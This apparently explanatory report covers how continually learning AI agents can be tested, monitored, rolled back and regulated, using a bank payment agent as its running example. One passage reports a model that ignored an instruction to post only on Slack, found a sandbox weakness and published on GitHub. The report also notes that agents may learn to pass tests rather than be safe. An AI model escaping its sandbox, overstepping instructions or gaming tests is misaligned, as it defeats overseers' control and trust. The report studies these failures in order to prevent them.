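Supporters reply that a guarantee can be useful without being certain or covering everything. A model that includes its own uncertainty can give an upper limit on the probability of harm, and a monitor can switch to a safe fallback when events stop matching the model. Supporters also expect AI to write much of the models and proofs. That would make proofs easier to produce, but people would still have to establish that the model fits the world.

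Garby and colleagues' computer-checked theorems cover every program that an agent can write in their language. But the theorems don't address whether a file deserves the agent's trust, which the two successful attacks depended on. For the payment agent, proving that the cap holds takes only arithmetic and a correct record of payments. The bank would need a model of which customers are honest to prove that the agent never helps a thief, and it doesn't have one.

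## How can an agent be tested and corrected while it keeps changing?

The most practical approach is to hold back what an agent learns and release it in versions. Developers test each version, give it to a few users first and keep the old one ready to restore. But some learning, such as the payment agent's figure m for each customer, has to take effect at once. Developers can limit how far such learning goes and use simulations to study where it leads. Restoring an old version removes what the agent has learned since, but does not reverse the effects of its actions.

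### Why test results expire

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 1,000 payments without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. If a failure means an €800 theft, that still allows an average loss of €2.40 per payment. Showing that the agent fails less than once in 100,000 payments would take about 300,000 payments without a failure.

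A frozen agent can build up such a record over time, but if an agent changes after every 1,000 payments, each new version starts without one. If 300 versions in a row have made no mistakes, the bank knows that they were good on average, but not whether the 301st still looks up payees in the fraud register.

The bank could test each version on many more stored payments before using it. But an agent that learns from being tested may learn to pass tests instead of learning to be safe, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, so the bank should test a copy with learning switched off. Reusing the same tests is also risky. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives the extreme case of a version that gets every stored test case right and everything else wrong.

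### Linking one version to the next

The bank can carry over some evidence by comparing decisions. A new version can fail only where the old one fails or where the two decide differently, so

failure rate of new version ≤ failure rate of old version + rate of different decisions

Suppose the old version handled 30,000 payments without a failure, which implies a failure rate of at most 0.01%. If the new version makes the same decisions as the old one on 10,000 recent payments, the two differ on at most 0.03% of payments, so the new version's failure rate is at most 0.04%. Each of the first two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is 90%. The bank doesn't need to know the right decision for any of the 10,000 payments. If the versions disagree on 50 of them, staff can check just those 50.

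The bank should compare each new version with the one it tested thoroughly, because small differences between successive versions add up. The old test result must also still apply to current payments, and it may not if payments have drifted since the test.

The risk of approving a bad version also grows with the number of updates. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one of 20 bad versions passes is 64%. Sun and colleagues prevent this by dividing a single error allowance among all future updates. Halving the share with each update would also work, but their shares shrink more slowly in the long run. Update number r gets a share of 6/(π²r²), which is 61% for the first, 15% for the second and 0.6% for the tenth.

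With a total error allowance of 5% across all updates, the first update must pass about 1,160 tests with no failures to show a failure rate below 0.3%, and the hundredth must pass about 4,230. This number grows slowly enough for testing to remain practical.

Sun and colleagues tried this on two AI analysts, one that judged whether two drug products deliver the same dose to the body and one that decided whether to launch a new app feature. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed an update in each of ten rounds. The target false positive rate was 5%. Without checks, the rate reached 9.8% for the drug analyst and 18.3% for the app analyst. With the new method, it stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4%, and the analysts' ability to detect real effects was 82% and 96% of what was possible with the best valid updates.

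The method needs new test cases with known answers for every update, so the researchers simulated them. A bank could simulate thefts, but the guarantee would cover only the kinds of theft it thought to simulate. The researchers mostly tested the analysts' fixed decision rules without running the language model, which took far fewer resources than testing a free-acting agent would.

### Testing where learning leads

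If a million customers each have an agent that learns separately, nobody can test every version. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing trajectories, meaning the way behaviour develops with experience. Evaluators would let many copies of an agent learn for a long time in a simulated environment. The inputs could follow a script, come from simulated users who react to the agent, or be chosen by the agent itself. At regular intervals, evaluators would switch off learning and measure what each copy can do and tends to do.

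A bank could run 1,000 copies of its agent through a simulated year, with a patient thief in 100 of the simulations, and test each copy every month. The results would show which behaviours the agent can develop and how often it develops them. The bank could also use the results to train a monitor that forecasts an agent's behaviour from its current state and likely next inputs.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles. The agent's learning may be chaotic, like the weather, and therefore impossible to forecast far ahead. It may also have several attractors, which are states that the agent settles into and rarely leaves. The agent may never reach some of these in the sandbox.

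The payment agent has two such states if the bank drops the calls to customers and the agent just refuses payments above 3m. Suppose a customer starts making payments of €400. If m is €134, the limit is €402, so the payments go through and m climbs towards €400. If m is €133, the limit is €399, so the agent refuses every payment and m never moves. A sandbox in which every simulated customer starts above €134 would miss the problem. Testing can therefore prove in a single run that a bad state exists, but it can't rule one out, however many runs go well.

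Developers can make agents easier to forecast. With the calls, both values of m rise towards €400, and each payment shrinks the difference between them by a tenth, from €1 to about 12 cents after 20 payments. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend update rules that shrink differences in this way. They also suggest limiting how much experience an agent can gather before a review, and pausing or reversing its learning when forecasts become unreliable.

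In response to objections, they argue that existing output filters are not enough. Developers adjust these filters to the version they released, so the filters may miss new kinds of failure or catch them too late. They also argue that testing after every learning step, as researchers do with simpler learning systems, works for a few well-defined tasks but not for a general-purpose agent that learns separately for each user. They accept that it may be impossible for any general-purpose learning agent to avoid chaos and multiple attractors, and argue that only experiments can settle this.

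The proposal is still mostly a plan. The one working forecast it cites covers only learning within a single context. A simulated thief can try only what its designers have made possible.

### What reliability measurements leave out

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the reliability of current agents for Princeton's HAL project. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, and ran each task five times. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

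(2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones were not reliably better. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks, although accuracy rose considerably.

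The agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but on the general tasks they were no better at telling which attempts had failed. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the bank choose which payments to check.

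Rabanser and colleagues ran the same tasks repeatedly without letting the agent learn between runs, so their figures don't show how experience changes it. An agent could score perfectly on their tests and still become unsafe after a month of use. They also didn't test the agent under attack. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends also testing whether agents with memory can recover and whether people can still govern them. The bank could extend the consistency test by giving five copies of its agent the same month of payments and then comparing their decisions.

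### Failures that appear only in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, it behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the public instructions for the task called for a submission on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published the results on GitHub.

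OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and added a monitor that looks at the whole run and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor, so OpenAI restored limited access.

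The replay is fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these failures. It is more informative that OpenAI saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed. The case concerns long runs, not lasting learning, but short tests are at least as unlikely to reveal what an agent will do after months of learning.

### Testing an update against the old version

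Suppose the payment agent has drafted new notes and a revised procedure over the past month, and the bank wants to use them. The bank first saves a checkpoint of the current agent, which must include the notes, every customer's m, the instructions, the installed skills and the exact version of the language model. If the model's provider later withdraws that version, the bank can't fully restore the agent.

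The bank then tests the new version on tasks that the old one could do, including safety checks. *AgentDevel* (2026), a method for releasing self-improving agents, keeps one official version, allows one candidate at a time, and closely examines tasks that change from pass to fail. A higher total score can hide these failures. For example, a candidate might pass 955 of 1,000 tests when the old version passed 950, but it may have fixed 25 cases and broken 20, and the broken ones may include the check for stolen accounts.

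Some of these changes are due to chance. If an unchanged agent has an 80% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, about 16 of them will pass on one run and fail on the next, which would look like regressions. The bank therefore needs to run important tests several times. It also can't run only the tests related to the update, the way developers of ordinary software often do. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) explains that it's not possible to tell from a change to a language-model agent which test questions it will affect.

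All this testing takes many runs. In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reduced the number by running several candidates through the tasks in the same random order and stopping once they had enough evidence. This let them reuse each result from the current version in every comparison. In six series of updates in which Qwen 3.5-9B rewrote its own instructions, their best method needed only 19.4% of the possible test runs on average and made no wrong decisions. Its guarantee applies only to the fixed set of tasks used in testing.

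Keeping every version that scores higher works badly, as Gao and colleagues also found. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small Qwen2.5 models with 40 reused problems. When there was one real improvement among many useless changes, 30% to 42% of the changes the rule accepted brought no improvement. When there was no real improvement to find, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. A betting test like the one in TRUST accepted the real improvement and almost nothing else. Its 5% error limit applies to each change separately, so it could still accept about five of 100 useless changes.

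### Releasing it to a few customers

The bank can next run the new version in shadow mode, where it decides on real payments but only the old version's decisions take effect. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow mode for high-risk uses. Where the software directly influences what users do, the paper recommends limited releases with stopping rules set in advance. Shadow mode puts no money at risk, but it can't show how customers and thieves would react to the new version.

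For that, the bank could give the new version to a random 1% of customers and compare their results with those of another random 1% who stay on the old version during the same weeks. Last month's results would be a worse baseline, because fraud may have changed since then. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that drift can also corrupt the new version, since the bank may have trained it on unusual data. The two versions need separate notes, or the old one will learn from the new one's mistakes.

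Suppose each group makes 1,000 payments a day. If staff run an ordinary 5% significance test after each day and stop at the first significant difference, the chance of a false alarm reaches about 19% after ten days and keeps rising. In a betting test, each theft in the new version's group multiplies the evidence against that version by 1.5, and each theft in the other group multiplies it by 0.5. If the alarm is set to go off when the evidence reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5% however often staff look, even if a wave of Christmas fraud hits both groups equally.

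If the new version lets through thefts in 0.3% of payments and the old one in 0.1%, the evidence typically reaches 20 after about 23 thefts. The two groups would have that many thefts within six days, but if customers take six weeks to dispute them, the alarm comes after about 48 days. By then the new version has let through 96 extra thefts worth about €77,000. If the bank had given all customers the new version at once, the same delay would have cost about €7.7 million.

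The bank should add each failure it finds to its tests. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a language-model application whose developers expanded their tests from 59 to 133 scenarios over more than 20 releases. Scores on the expanded tests aren't comparable with earlier scores unless the developers also run the old version of the application on the new tests.

### Undoing what the agent has learned

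When the alarm sounds, the bank can restore the checkpoint. This also removes everything useful the agent has learned since it was saved, so the bank may prefer to remove only the harmful part. This is easiest when the harmful part is a written note, although staff also have to find any notes based on it.

Undoing a lesson is harder when each lesson changes the same number. Suppose a customer's m is €100. A fraudulent payment of €400 raises it to €130, and a genuine payment of €200 then raises it to €137. Subtracting the €30 that the fraud added gives €107, but without the fraud m would be €110, because the genuine payment would have raised it by €10 instead of €7. The bank has to go back to €100 and repeat the later updates without the fraudulent payment.

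Undoing the effect of bad data is quick if the agent has learned only a single number. For a neural network, it means retraining from an old checkpoint without the bad data, because one example can shift millions of weights and change the effect of every later example. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights directly. The initiative suggests tracking whether the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour survive each update, but the tools for this don't exist yet.

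An old checkpoint can also be out of date. If the bank restores one from six weeks ago, it may bring back a supplier's old account number or a weakness that thieves have since discovered. Staff should test the restored version on current cases before relying on it.

### Actions already taken stay taken

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo what an agent has already done, such as paying out money. OpenAI quickly withdrew its model's submission on GitHub, but other participants had already seen it and used its method in their own entries. One of those participants was an AI agent running on Opus 4.7.

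A rollback can cause new harm. Suppose the agent pays a supplier at 9:00, and at 10:00 the bank restores the agent to its 8:00 checkpoint. The agent no longer has a record of the payment and may send it again. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) proposes giving each action a key that stays the same when the agent retries it, so that the receiving system can recognise a duplicate. It also recommends keeping a lasting record of who authorised each action, what effect it had and how to compensate for it.

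The bank would have to keep these records outside the agent's learned state, so that a rollback doesn't erase them. The records would also help staff work out which payments to try to recall and which customers to refund. Erman and colleagues present only a design and a plan for testing it, and they don't consider attackers who tamper with the records.

### What regulators require

Regulators in medicine and aviation have had to decide whether a product may keep learning after they approve it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. The FDA's 2024 guidance covers updates the software makes automatically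 as well as those people make.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, these systems need a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page states that the Act also requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers must also take appropriate measures against data poisoning. The text mentions attacks on training data but not on an agent's memory, although its general duty to resist manipulation probably covers both.

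These rules don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Most of the technical standards are still unfinished. The bank's agent would probably not count as high-risk anyway, because the list includes credit scoring but exempts fraud detection.

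European aviation guidance is more restrictive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that finish training before approval, so it excludes learning in operation.

The American and EU approaches suit learning that people can describe in advance. For example, the bank could specify that m moves a tenth of the way towards each genuine payment and always stays between €50 and €500. Describing what an agent may write in its notes is much harder, since a single sentence can change how it treats every customer. A plan for such an agent would have to specify the tests that each new set of notes must pass and limits that hold whatever the notes contain. The plan would also have to include continued monitoring, because an attacker can wait until the approval tests are over.
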